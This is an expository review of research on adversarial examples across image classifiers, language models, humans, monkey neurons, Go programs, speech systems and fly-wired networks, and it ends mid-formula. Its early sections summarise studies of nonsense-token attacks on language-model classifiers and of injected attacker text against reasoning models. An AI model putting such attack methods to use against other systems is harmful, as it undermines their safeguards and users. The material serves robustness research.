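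*Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that base models couldn't write coherent text after an unusually split prompt, while versions with post-training coped much better. Most of the improvement came from the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example answers. So learning to be an assistant reduced this weakness, when one would expect it to increase the weakness if the Assistant persona were the cause. The base models' output sometimes showed an understanding of the prompt, so part of their difficulty may have been in writing rather than reading.

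*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of nonsense chosen by search. The team turned base models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive, then added a short run of meaningless tokens to the end of each text and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. On film reviews, the added tokens fooled a model with 7.6 million weights almost every time, but fooled one with about 12 billion less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was fooled more often than one with 124 million. On a task about word lengths, size made no difference.

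Training on attacked text protected models better than making them larger. On several tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of training, and with further rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas with photographs this kind of training usually lowers it. However, the tasks were simple and the strings were short.

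The models had been trained to ignore nonsense at the very end of the text. Their resistance extended to nonsense from a different, weaker search method, but it weakened when the nonsense was moved. When it came near the end instead, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. When it came at the start, no model reliably kept its resistance, so the models had not learned to ignore nonsense wherever it appears.

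None of these classifiers had been trained to play an assistant, so the Assistant persona can't explain why the nonsense worked on them. Their weakness looks much like that of image classifiers. In both, an irrelevant addition changes the answer, and training on attacked examples greatly reduces the effect. This similarity doesn't show whether an unreadable prompt, such as the garbled soil request, works the same way.

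### More reasoning before the answer

Many recent language models can reason in writing before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 models arithmetic problems containing an attacker's text, which the models were supposed to ignore. In many cases the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any adversarial training. Much of the attacker's text was readable, so this is mainly evidence about misleading instructions. But longer reasoning also helped when the attacker inserted numbers that matched no real tokens and so had no readable meaning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, saw similar gains in smaller open models, but when attackers could read the reasoning, longer reasoning made attacks more successful.

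Reasoning helps less with attacked pictures. McDonald and colleagues suspected that a model can't reason its way to the right answer if the attack has already spoiled what it takes from the picture. They compared models that had received different amounts of adversarial training, using 200 photographs and copies that an attacker had altered to fool other models:

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean: without → with reasoning | Attacked: without → with reasoning |
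|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

For the two models with adversarial training, reasoning added about as much on attacked pictures as on clean ones, while for the ordinary model it added about half as much on attacked pictures as on clean ones. The gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points on attacked copies differ by only six of the 200 pictures, so the table alone is weak evidence. But two much larger models without adversarial training fit the pattern. Reasoning raised the 72-billion-weight model from 13.0% to 18.0% on attacked pictures, and a 90-billion-weight model only from 27.0% to 27.5%. In another test, a model trained to reason at length gained much from extra reasoning only after the team had made its image-processing part more robust.

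McDonald and colleagues also attacked these models directly, trying to make them call a round football a cube. The perturbation that fooled the ordinary model looked like noise, and the ball still looked round. The attack fooled the most robust model only by making the ball look like a cube. When the prompt repeated that the ball was round, the attack had to produce a more convincing cube.

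## Experiments with human observers

Researchers usually judge by eye whether an attack looks like noise or a real object, as McDonald and colleagues did with their football. This can miss a small effect on other people, and it doesn't show which label people would pick if they had to choose one. Several teams have therefore tested volunteers, and others have recorded brain activity in people and in a monkey.

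### Guessing the label of a fooling image

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether fooling images are as unrecognisable as their makers said. They ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people in total, usually 200 per experiment. In the first, people saw 48 fooling images that AlexNet, an early image classifier, had labelled as familiar objects. Each image appeared with AlexNet's label and another drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. People had as long as they wanted to guess which label AlexNet had given. They chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

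Zhou and Firestone put more weight on another figure, the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance, which was 98% in that experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this figure hides how often people disagreed with the network. They calculated the average agreement from the same data:

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
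|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between AlexNet's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Choose between AlexNet's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Choose among all 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Find the picture of static that matches a label, out of eight | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Name the digit a network saw in a perturbed digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Choose a label for a photograph with a patch of noise in one corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
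| Choose a label for a 3D object with a misleading texture | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

When people chose among 48 labels, anyone who matched AlexNet on just two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of people would meet that standard blindfolded. None of the 335 participants matched the network on even half of the images. But 10% agreement is almost five times the chance rate, so people did get some information from the images.

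Much of the agreement came from a few images. One that AlexNet called a chain-link fence looks like one, but on 21 of the 48 images people did no better than chance. To see what people were using on the others, Dujmović and colleagues gave 200 new volunteers ten of the images with four labels each. People chose AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time when the three alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the researchers had picked alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image. That is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, AlexNet chose "volcano" from 1,000 options for a glowing orange curve, with over 99% confidence. People could see the curve, but it fitted a lighter, a missile or a table lamp about as well.

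The choice of image matters as much as the choice of labels. The same search had produced several images for each class, all labelled confidently by the network. When Dujmović and colleagues showed people the image that looked least like its class, agreement fell below chance. They also made their own static by raising a class's probability step by step, and asked people which of three pictures matched a label. People performed at chance overall, and they didn't match any single picture reliably more often than that. Zhou and Firestone's volunteers had done better with static, but they saw only eight pictures, many of which show a small object near the centre when inspected closely.

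In a final test, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. Two networks chosen at random agreed on the label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels shared features with the image. These images therefore fool the networks through something the networks share with each other but not with people. The networks were all image classifiers trained on similar photographs, so the result can't show which of these similarities explains their agreement.

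Zhou and Firestone suggest that people and networks differ partly because their tasks differ. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, but a classifier must choose a label from its list. That may explain why a network calls an orange curve a volcano. It does less to explain why the network is so confident, or why it finds an object in static that gives people no basis for a guess.

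### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

People usually judge a perturbed photograph by its original content. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reduced that content's influence by showing each picture for only about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. The 38 participants then had about two seconds to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog.

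The team couldn't search a human brain for weak spots, so it built the perturbations against ten networks at once and hoped they would transfer to people. It also put a layer in front of some of the networks that, like the eye, kept the middle of the picture sharp and blurred it more towards the edges. The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. People could see the changes but, given enough time, could still tell which animal the picture showed.

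Any visible pattern might cause mistakes simply by degrading the picture. As a control, the team flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph, which kept its strength and texture but no longer lined it up with the animal. The team tested both versions on two networks it had not used to find the perturbations. The flipped perturbations changed these networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright ones fooled them 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright version, though the difference was only borderline for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for what appears to be the same group of people, the upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points more than the flipped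 ones.

Another condition left the correct answer out of the options. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups of pictures (pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes). If the perturbation had only degraded the image, they should have chosen each answer equally often. The perturbation therefore pushed people towards a particular class, as it did the networks.

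Some of the extra mistakes may still have occurred because a strong perturbation that lines up with the animal hides the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the muzzle. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed 50 other people the cats and dogs with no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. Hidden features can't explain the results for the aeroplane images, which contained no cat or dog.

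Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people are rarely fooled when they have time. The brain has many connections that carry signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, and these may correct the first impression. The networks in the experiment lacked such connections. Alternatively, people may have serious weaknesses even with unlimited time, but ones that attacks built on this kind of network don't exploit. The experiment can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

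### Small changes with no time limit

A time limit was not essential. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. Both copies had the same visible content, so it couldn't favour either answer. The changes were at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255, in the range that researchers use against networks. Three versions of the experiment, each with about 390 people, used different pairs:

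- One copy perturbed to look more like its own class to a network, and the other to look less like it. People chose the more cat-like of two cats, for example.
- One copy perturbed towards another class, and the other with the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- The two copies perturbed towards different classes. The question alternated between the two, so that people might have to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

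In all three versions, people chose the networks' favoured copy slightly more often than chance. The average bias was about 4 points in the first version and 6 points in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the change but was already detectable at 2 steps.

Each design has a weakness that another addresses. A network might make a picture more cat-like just by sharpening it, which would explain the first result but not the second. In the second design, the unflipped copies looked more distorted, but a separate check found that people weren't choosing on that basis. The third uses the same two pictures with two different questions, and people's choices changed with the question. Neither sharpness nor distortion would produce that change, so people must be picking up something about the classes themselves.

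The effect was far weaker in people than in networks. At 2 steps in the third version, people made the choice favoured by the perturbation 52% of the time, while a network not used to build the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. People also made few errors when naming what a single picture showed, even at 16 steps. So the panda would still look like a panda to them, but if asked which of two copies looked more like a gibbon, they might pick the altered one slightly more often than chance.

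This supports part of what Ilyas and colleagues argued, that perturbations contain real evidence for the wrong class. People seem able to use a little of that evidence, though far less than networks do. How much they can use also depends on the network used to make the perturbation. When shown two pictures perturbed towards the same class, 396 people tended to choose the one made with a transformer over the one made with a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and human vision relies heavily on edges.

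In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate how modified various pictures looked, with untouched photographs as the control. The altered pictures came from six attacks that put no limit on pixel changes and instead recolour objects or redraw the picture with an image generator. People rated the pictures from all six as more modified than real photographs, although the attacks were designed to escape notice. However, people can notice that a picture has been altered and still recognise what it shows.

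### Perturbations built on robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that how much small perturbations affect people depends on the network used to build them, whereas the evidence so far suggests that they barely affect people. They built perturbations with four copies of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. One copy had ordinary training, and three had adversarial training of different strengths. They recruited 119 people online to view the resulting pictures. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern after it, and people then chose one of nine animal categories.

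The perturbations could have a straight-line length of up to 30. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that length would change each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. Two photographs at this resolution are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of length 30 don't stop people from recognising what is in a picture.

Perturbations built on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at the full length. Those built on a network with moderate adversarial training changed about 90% of people's answers. They could also steer people towards a chosen animal, which people then named 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending the picture with a real photograph of the target animal, using a change of the same length, had no such effect. Showing the pictures for anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the effect wasn't just due to hurried viewing.

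The two networks share the same design and training photographs and differ only in training method, yet people found one network's perturbations meaningless and the other's very meaningful. Neural networks and high-dimensional pictures therefore don't necessarily give rise to meaningless perturbations. At least for photographs, the meaninglessness comes from how engineers usually train the networks.

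It is less clear whether Gaziv and colleagues fooled anyone. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the original photograph's category. But if an attack gives a dog the visible features of a bird, and most people then see a bird, the image may have become a picture of a bird. Bartoldson and colleagues removed attacked pictures from their scores for this kind of reason. Under the usual scoring, people would have a robust accuracy of only about 10% for changes of this length. Either that figure understates how robust human vision is, or limiting straight-line distance is a poor way to define changes that preserve meaning.

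Training networks only to be more accurate doesn't bring attacks on them closer to human vision in the same way. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, attacked 283 networks, most of them trained in the ordinary way. More accurate networks took larger changes to fool, with a rank correlation of 0.70, but the changes fell less on the parts of a picture that people find useful for recognising the object, with a correlation of −0.53. The team identified those parts from an existing collection of human-made maps, and didn't test whether the attacks misled anyone. When the team trained networks to rely on the same parts as people, the attacks concentrated there, distorting a monkey's face, for example, but not the background.

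### Recordings from the brain

A perturbation might disturb the brain without changing what a person reports. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) looked for this in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Three people, one of them a member of the team, viewed each picture in the scanner for two seconds while judging whether it showed an animal. The pictures were 40 photographs, 40 perturbed copies that AlexNet mislabelled, and 40 noise-like images that AlexNet gave the same labels as the photographs.

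The researchers measured how differently each of five visual areas responded to every pair of original photographs. They did the same for the perturbed copies and the noise images, then compared the patterns of differences. In all five areas, the pattern for the perturbed copies resembled the pattern for the originals more closely than the pattern for the noise images did. The brain's responses therefore followed what people see rather than the labels AlexNet gave.

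More surprisingly, in AlexNet's first six layers the perturbed copies also resembled the photographs more than the noise images did. The difference shrank in later layers, was no longer clear in the seventh, and reversed only in the final output. Zhang and colleagues present this as a mismatch between AlexNet's internal activity and its answers. The result also suggests that most of the network responds to a perturbed photograph much as the brain does, and that the error builds up gradually.

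These pictures were built to fool AlexNet, so a normal response in the brain doesn't show that the brain is hard to fool. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, tried to attack the brain more directly. They showed a monkey each picture for a tenth of a second and recorded from 21 sites in its inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of vision that helps recognise objects.

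The team couldn't compute a gradient through the monkey's neurons, so it trained a network to predict how each site would respond, and attacked that network instead. It showed the monkey the resulting pictures, used the recorded responses to improve the network, and repeated this over six days. It measured the sensitivity of a site as the average of

|r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ

where r(x) is the response to a picture x, δ is the perturbation, and σ is how much the site's response normally varies from one picture to another. A sensitivity of 1 means that the perturbation changes the response by as much as this normal variation.

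Single units near the output of an ordinary ResNet50 had a sensitivity above 10. The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive, but units in two networks with adversarial training were slightly less sensitive still. On average, a perturbation with a length of about 4 was enough to raise a site's response to its least effective kind of picture to the level of its response to the most effective kind. At a length of 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their most effective pictures. Random noise and blends with other pictures had much smaller effects.

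Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that sensitivity in individual neurons doesn't imply that the animal's perception is equally sensitive. Recognition depends on many neurons together, and a perturbation that disturbs one site may leave the overall pattern intact. The experiment didn't test what the monkey thought it saw, and Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that it wasn't fooled. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the networks, since the experiment also compared their single units rather than their final answers.

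A study by Yuan and colleagues, which Veerabadran and colleagues describe, came closer to testing perception. It used a network model of face-selective neurons in monkeys to alter pictures, and both monkeys and people judged the pictures as the model predicted. But the changes were easy to see, so the study doesn't show that a faint perturbation aimed at neurons can mislead a monkey or a person.

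### Pictures that divide robust networks

In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues reported evidence in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that robust networks do not see roughly as people do, even if perturbations built on those networks make sense to people. They looked for pictures that two robust networks would confidently label differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a container ship. At least one of the networks must disagree with people about any such picture.

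In an earlier version of this test, team member Tal Golan and two other researchers had adjusted pixels directly. With two robust networks, that often produced pictures that people couldn't recognise. Reznik and colleagues instead adjusted the settings of an image generator, so that every picture contained something like an object. They used four robust networks and eight classes and kept 1,008 pictures. Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, with no time limit, choosing between the two networks' labels and saying how certain they were. Ten people judged each picture, so the team could compare a network's prediction of one person's choice with a prediction based on the other nine people's choices.

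| Predictor of one person's answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| One of the two networks that the picture was built to divide | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four networks, on pictures built to divide the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The high figure for people shows that the pictures weren't just ambiguous. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people agreed on, or on answers that people were certain of.

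The near-chance scores in the first row of the table don't measure how far robust networks in general are from people. The two networks being compared always gave opposite answers, so each person agreed with exactly one of them, and the average score of the four networks had to be 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one network was closer to people than the others. In a simulation in which people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. No network stood out in the real data, so none of the four is much closer to human perception than the others.

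The 17 other networks are better evidence for that, because the team hadn't used them to build or choose the pictures. On average, their answers matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time, while two people's answers matched 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks did not match people any better than the less robust ones.

This is compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' findings. Adversarial training forces a network to give the same answer for images close to each training photograph, which seems to make it rely on patterns that people also use. It does not constrain the network's answers for pictures far from any photograph. A network can therefore be useful for finding changes that alter what people see, even if its boundary between lions and ships differs from theirs.

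### Unequal access

In all these experiments, the attacker could use a network's gradient to design pictures that would fool it, but had to design the pictures for people using something other than a person and hope that they would fool people too. For example, Zimmerli and colleagues found that their geometric patterns didn't fool people, but they had chosen those patterns for their ability to fool networks, and nobody had searched for the patterns that would most confuse a person.

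The difference matters because networks also look harder to fool when an attack isn't aimed at them. The four networks in the study by Reznik and colleagues agreed with people on about two-thirds of the pictures built to make other networks disagree, but on only half of those built to make them disagree. In a more extreme case, Nakkiran's perturbations, which were designed not to transfer, show that a system can resist an attack on a near-identical system and still be easy to fool directly. People may also have weaknesses that only an attack aimed at them would expose, and these may differ from person to person.

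Searching for such inputs by testing people directly would be very slow. Measuring the effect of each value in a large picture separately would take at least 150,528 trials, and no participant in the experiments by Elsayed and colleagues completed more than 950. The search would be even harder than these numbers suggest, because a person gives one answer rather than a list of probabilities, and changing a single value would almost never alter that answer. People's attention and eye movements also vary from trial to trial, while a network usually gives the same output each time it receives the same input.

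Experiments with better models of the brain have tended to find larger effects. At a perturbation length of 1, the change that Guo and colleagues produced in the monkey's neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, as their model improved. Gaziv and colleagues found almost no effect on people with an ordinary network and a 90% change in their answers with a robust one. The measured effects are therefore lower bounds, and nobody knows how much larger they would be with a perfect model of a person's vision.

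There is also a theoretical reason to expect people to have some adversarial examples. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier of high-dimensional inputs that makes mistakes on randomly corrupted pictures must also misclassify some pictures close to ordinary ones. People make mistakes on randomly corrupted pictures, so the argument applies to them. It doesn't imply that the same pictures fool people and networks, or that the pictures that fool people are as close to ordinary photographs as those that fool networks.

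Unequal access probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Veerabadran and colleagues compared people with a network that the attacker also hadn't used to build the perturbations. The network followed the perturbation 85.3% of the time, at a strength where people followed it 52% of the time. This comparison still favours people somewhat, because the networks used to build the perturbations resembled the test network much more than they resembled a brain. But it shows that ordinary networks share a weakness that people mostly lack. So if every learner with high-dimensional inputs has adversarial examples, people's must be largely different from networks'.

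Even with equal access, researchers would need a way to decide when a person is wrong. They call a network's answer an error because people who look at the picture disagree with it. If a perturbation made everyone see a bird, however long they looked, most researchers would say the picture now showed a bird. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by treating what people see without a time limit as correct, but by that definition people with enough time can't be fooled. A fairer test would need a question whose answer doesn't depend on how the picture looks, such as which of two lines is longer. The attacker could then train a model on one person's answers, improve it over many sessions as Guo and colleagues did with the monkey, and use it to search for small changes that make that person answer wrongly.

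## Other kinds of system, and transfer between systems

Researchers can directly attack many machines that have little in common with an image classifier, which they can't do with people. If these machines are fooled too, the weakness can't come only from learning to predict text. Attacks that transfer between systems also help narrow down the cause.

### Classifiers without neurons

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked five kinds of classifier trained on handwritten digits. One was a neural network. The others were:

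- logistic regression
- a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between classes
- a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input
- nearest neighbours

All five were vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument covers the first two models on the list, but not the decision tree, whose output isn't a weighted sum. The tree is vulnerable because a slight change to a pixel near the cut-off in one of its tests can send the digit down a different branch. The perturbations for the tree made only about a tenth as much total change as those for the other models.

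The attacks also transferred. The support vector machine misclassified 91% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87%. The neural network was the hardest to fool with attacks built on other kinds of model, which worked at most 38% of the time, but attacks aimed directly at such networks fooled them almost every time. Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers that Amazon and Google hosted online, without knowing how the classifiers worked inside. They imitated each service with a logistic regression model trained on its answers to 800 queries, then attacked the imitation. The resulting inputs fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%.

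So a system doesn't need neurons to have adversarial examples. This favours the broadest candidate answer, that any learner with high-dimensional inputs has them. But most of these attacks could change each pixel by a quarter of its range or more. People can still read digits after such changes, but the experiment doesn't show that a decision tree would fail on changes as faint as those to the panda.

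### Speech recognition

An attacker can alter a recording so that a speech-recognition system transcribes words that nobody said. Such attacks work on the system the attacker had access to, but they have rarely worked on others. *SoK* (2020), a review of attacks on speech systems, tested thousands of altered recordings on models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. None of the recordings produced the attacker's words on a second model, even among its ten most likely transcriptions. Attacks failed to transfer even between models trained with the same seed, perhaps because other sources of randomness still made the models different.

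Researchers disagree about the reason. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) mentions vocabulary size and the use of recurrent networks, which process sound step by step, as possible factors. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) instead suggests that the attacks fitted one model too closely.

Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. Most attacks on speech recognition aim to produce a particular sentence, whereas an attack on a digit classifier often needs only a wrong digit. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) tried the easier goal of making the transcription begin with the extra word "But". The team made 100 altered recordings using each of five models and tested them on the other four. On average 18% worked, compared with 0% for attacks aimed at a full sentence. The full-sentence attacks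 were scored word by word, so the need to get every word right doesn't fully explain their failure.

### Go programs

The board game Go is a very different test because an opponent can only make legal moves, not add noise to the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacking program could query KataGo's neural network but had no access to its weights or gradients.

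The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. When the team added a rule to prevent this, further training produced a better attack, in which the attacking program lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

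The Go program KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and the length of the search is measured in visits. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet it lost 97% of 1,000 games to an attacking program. With 10 million visits per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacking program is weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it.

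One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. People can understand the strategy, copy it and defend against it, so it is not meaningless in the way that static or a garbled prompt is. It still resembles an adversarial example, because a search found a situation that people handle easily but a far stronger Go program gets badly wrong.

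KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers:

| Defence | New attacker's wins | Visits per move for the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
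| A vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 |

All three of these attackers captured rings. The defended programs nearly always beat the attackers they had trained against, but lost to variations in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these variations subtle and no harder to defend against. Another attacker, which beat the first defence 91% of the time at 512 visits, exploited a quite different weakness by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

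KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network, because it uses the same weights everywhere on the board, judges whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large groups. The third defence rules out this explanation, because it used a transformer, which is a different design, and lost in the same way. Tseng and colleagues think the cause is either deep learning in general or self-play, and neither depends on language. In self-play, a program learns by playing only against itself and may never explore such positions.

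The original attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. It won 2.5% against the transformer at 512 visits. These rates are low, but a program that loses to amateurs should win none of these games. Human players using the ring strategy have since beaten Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other programs. People can adapt the strategy to a new opponent, but the attacker still predicted its opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo. The success rate of a fixed attack can therefore greatly understate how much two systems share a weakness.

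### A network wired like a fly's visual system

Engineers designed all of these systems, but in *FlyHack* (October 2026), Dhawan attacked a model whose wiring comes from an animal. The model simulates 64 types of cell in the part of a fruit fly's brain that handles vision, connected as they are in real flies. Gradient-based training on film clips set the connection strengths so that the model could estimate which way things move. Dhawan compared ten trained copies with ordinary convolutional networks that had learned the same task.

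The inputs were short films of moving stripes, and an attack succeeded if it changed the estimated direction by more than 90 degrees. For stripes of moderate or low contrast, fooling the fly-wired models took a perturbation of 0.21 to 0.27 times the contrast. At moderate contrast, fooling a convolutional network with the same number of weights took only about 0.13. Larger convolutional networks required 0.15 to 0.25, so most of the fly-wired models' advantage disappeared.

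Random noise of the same maximum strength never reversed the direction in 660 tries. Dhawan also added plain stripes moving the opposite way. These reversed the fly-wired models' answer only when they were about twice as strong as the perturbation, which is enough to roughly cancel the original stripes. Dhawan suggests that the perturbation also adds opposite motion, but concentrates it where the model is most sensitive. If so, the perturbation contains some real evidence for the wrong answer, as Ilyas and colleagues argued for photographs. It is also far from faint, at about half the strength of the original stripes.

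Dhawan then tested transfer among all 50 available fly-wired models and six convolutional networks:

| Perturbation built on → tested on | Smallest strength that fooled the first model | Same fixed strength for all |
|---|---|---|
| Fly-wired → another fly-wired | 15% | 61% |
| Convolutional → another of the same size | 29% | 50% |
| Convolutional → another of a different size | 27% | 43% |
| Fly-wired → convolutional | 11% | 45% |
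| Convolutional → fly-wired | 11% | 25% |

The two kinds of model share some weaknesses, but the rates depend heavily on the strength of the attack, as does which kind shows more transfer within its own group. The figures for convolutional networks of the same size come from only 24 tests. The experiment shows that copying an animal's wiring doesn't remove the weakness from a trained network. It can't isolate the wiring's effect, because the models also differ in other ways, such as how long they trained and whether signals can loop back. It is also weak evidence about real flies, whose connection strengths didn't come from training on film clips.

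### What transfer can show

Suppose two networks start from different random weights and both label the same altered picture of a panda a gibbon. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because random changes of the same size almost never have this effect. The cause is probably something the networks share, such as patterns in their training data or the way they learned to turn pictures into labels.

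Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, showed how far shared data can go. They averaged all the handwritten 3s in a dataset, did the same for the 7s, and took the difference between the two averages. They then moved every digit a fixed distance along this difference, towards the other class. They didn't need to consult any model to do this, but it fooled all four kinds they tested:

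| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic (also uses products of pairs of pixels) | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The data alone determined the perturbation, so the models must have failed because of something they learned from the same digits. People could still read the digits easily, though a faint trace of another digit was visible in some. The same method worked on malware detectors that describe each program by 1,000 yes-or-no features. Changing fewer than ten features on average cut a linear model's accuracy from above 94% to 65%, and a neural network's to 72%.

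An attack can transfer between models that aren't identical. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far they had to move a digit in the direction of an attack before a network changed its answer. The distance averaged 1.64 for the first network and differed by only 0.32 for a second. Moving the digit by 5 will usually fool both networks, but stopping just past the point where the first changes its answer may not fool the second. This could explain why Dhawan's smallest perturbations transferred so rarely.

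A failure to transfer is harder to interpret. Tramèr and colleagues changed two pixels at the centre of each digit so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model could tell the digits apart by multiplying the two pixels, but a linear model can't multiply its inputs, so it still relied on the digit's shape. Small changes still fooled both models, but changes that fooled one didn't fool the other. Before the team altered the pixels, more than 60% of attacks had transferred between these two kinds of model. So two systems can be equally fragile without sharing any adversarial examples, if they rely on different patterns. The speech systems might be a real case of this.

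Low transfer can also result from the choice of attack. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) altered photographs to fool one convolutional network, then tested them on seven other ordinary classifiers. A simple multi-step attack fooled the first network 99.6% of the time but the others only 7.5% to 36.5% of the time. An attack designed to transfer, with the same limit on the size of the change, fooled the others 46% to 85% of the time, so the classifiers shared more weaknesses than the simple attack revealed.

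Transfer tests can't settle whether image classifiers and language models fail for the same reason. Testing transfer between two systems requires giving both the same input, and a classifier that takes only pixels can't process a text prompt. Transfer can at most show a common cause among language models and, separately, one among image classifiers.

### Same answers, different internals

In October 2025, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed a rule for which attacks transfer. They distinguish changes to the input from changes to the numbers inside a network. Consider a network that turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and computes its output from them with a list of weights w:

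f(x) = w · φ(x)

If a rotation matrix Q changes a network's internal numbers from φ(x) to Q⁻¹φ(x), and the output weights change from w to Qᵀw to compensate, the resulting network gives the same output as the original for every input.

If the first network's weights are (1, 0) and its internal numbers are (3, 4), its output is 3. In a second network rotated by a quarter turn, the weights are (0, 1), the internal numbers are (−4, 3), and the output is still 3. If an attacker changes the input so that the first network's internal numbers become (−2, 4), the second network's become (−4, −2), and both outputs fall to −2. The attack transfers perfectly, as it must when two networks compute the same function.

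Now suppose the attacker leaves the input unchanged and subtracts 5 from the first internal number. In the first network this has the same effect as before, and the output falls to −2. In the second network the internal numbers become (−9, 3), but the first has a weight of zero, so the output is still 3.

For a random rotation, the attack's effect on the second network as a fraction of its effect on the first is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. The fraction is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the change pushes the second network in the opposite direction to the one the attacker wanted. Its average is therefore zero. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

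√(2 / (πH))

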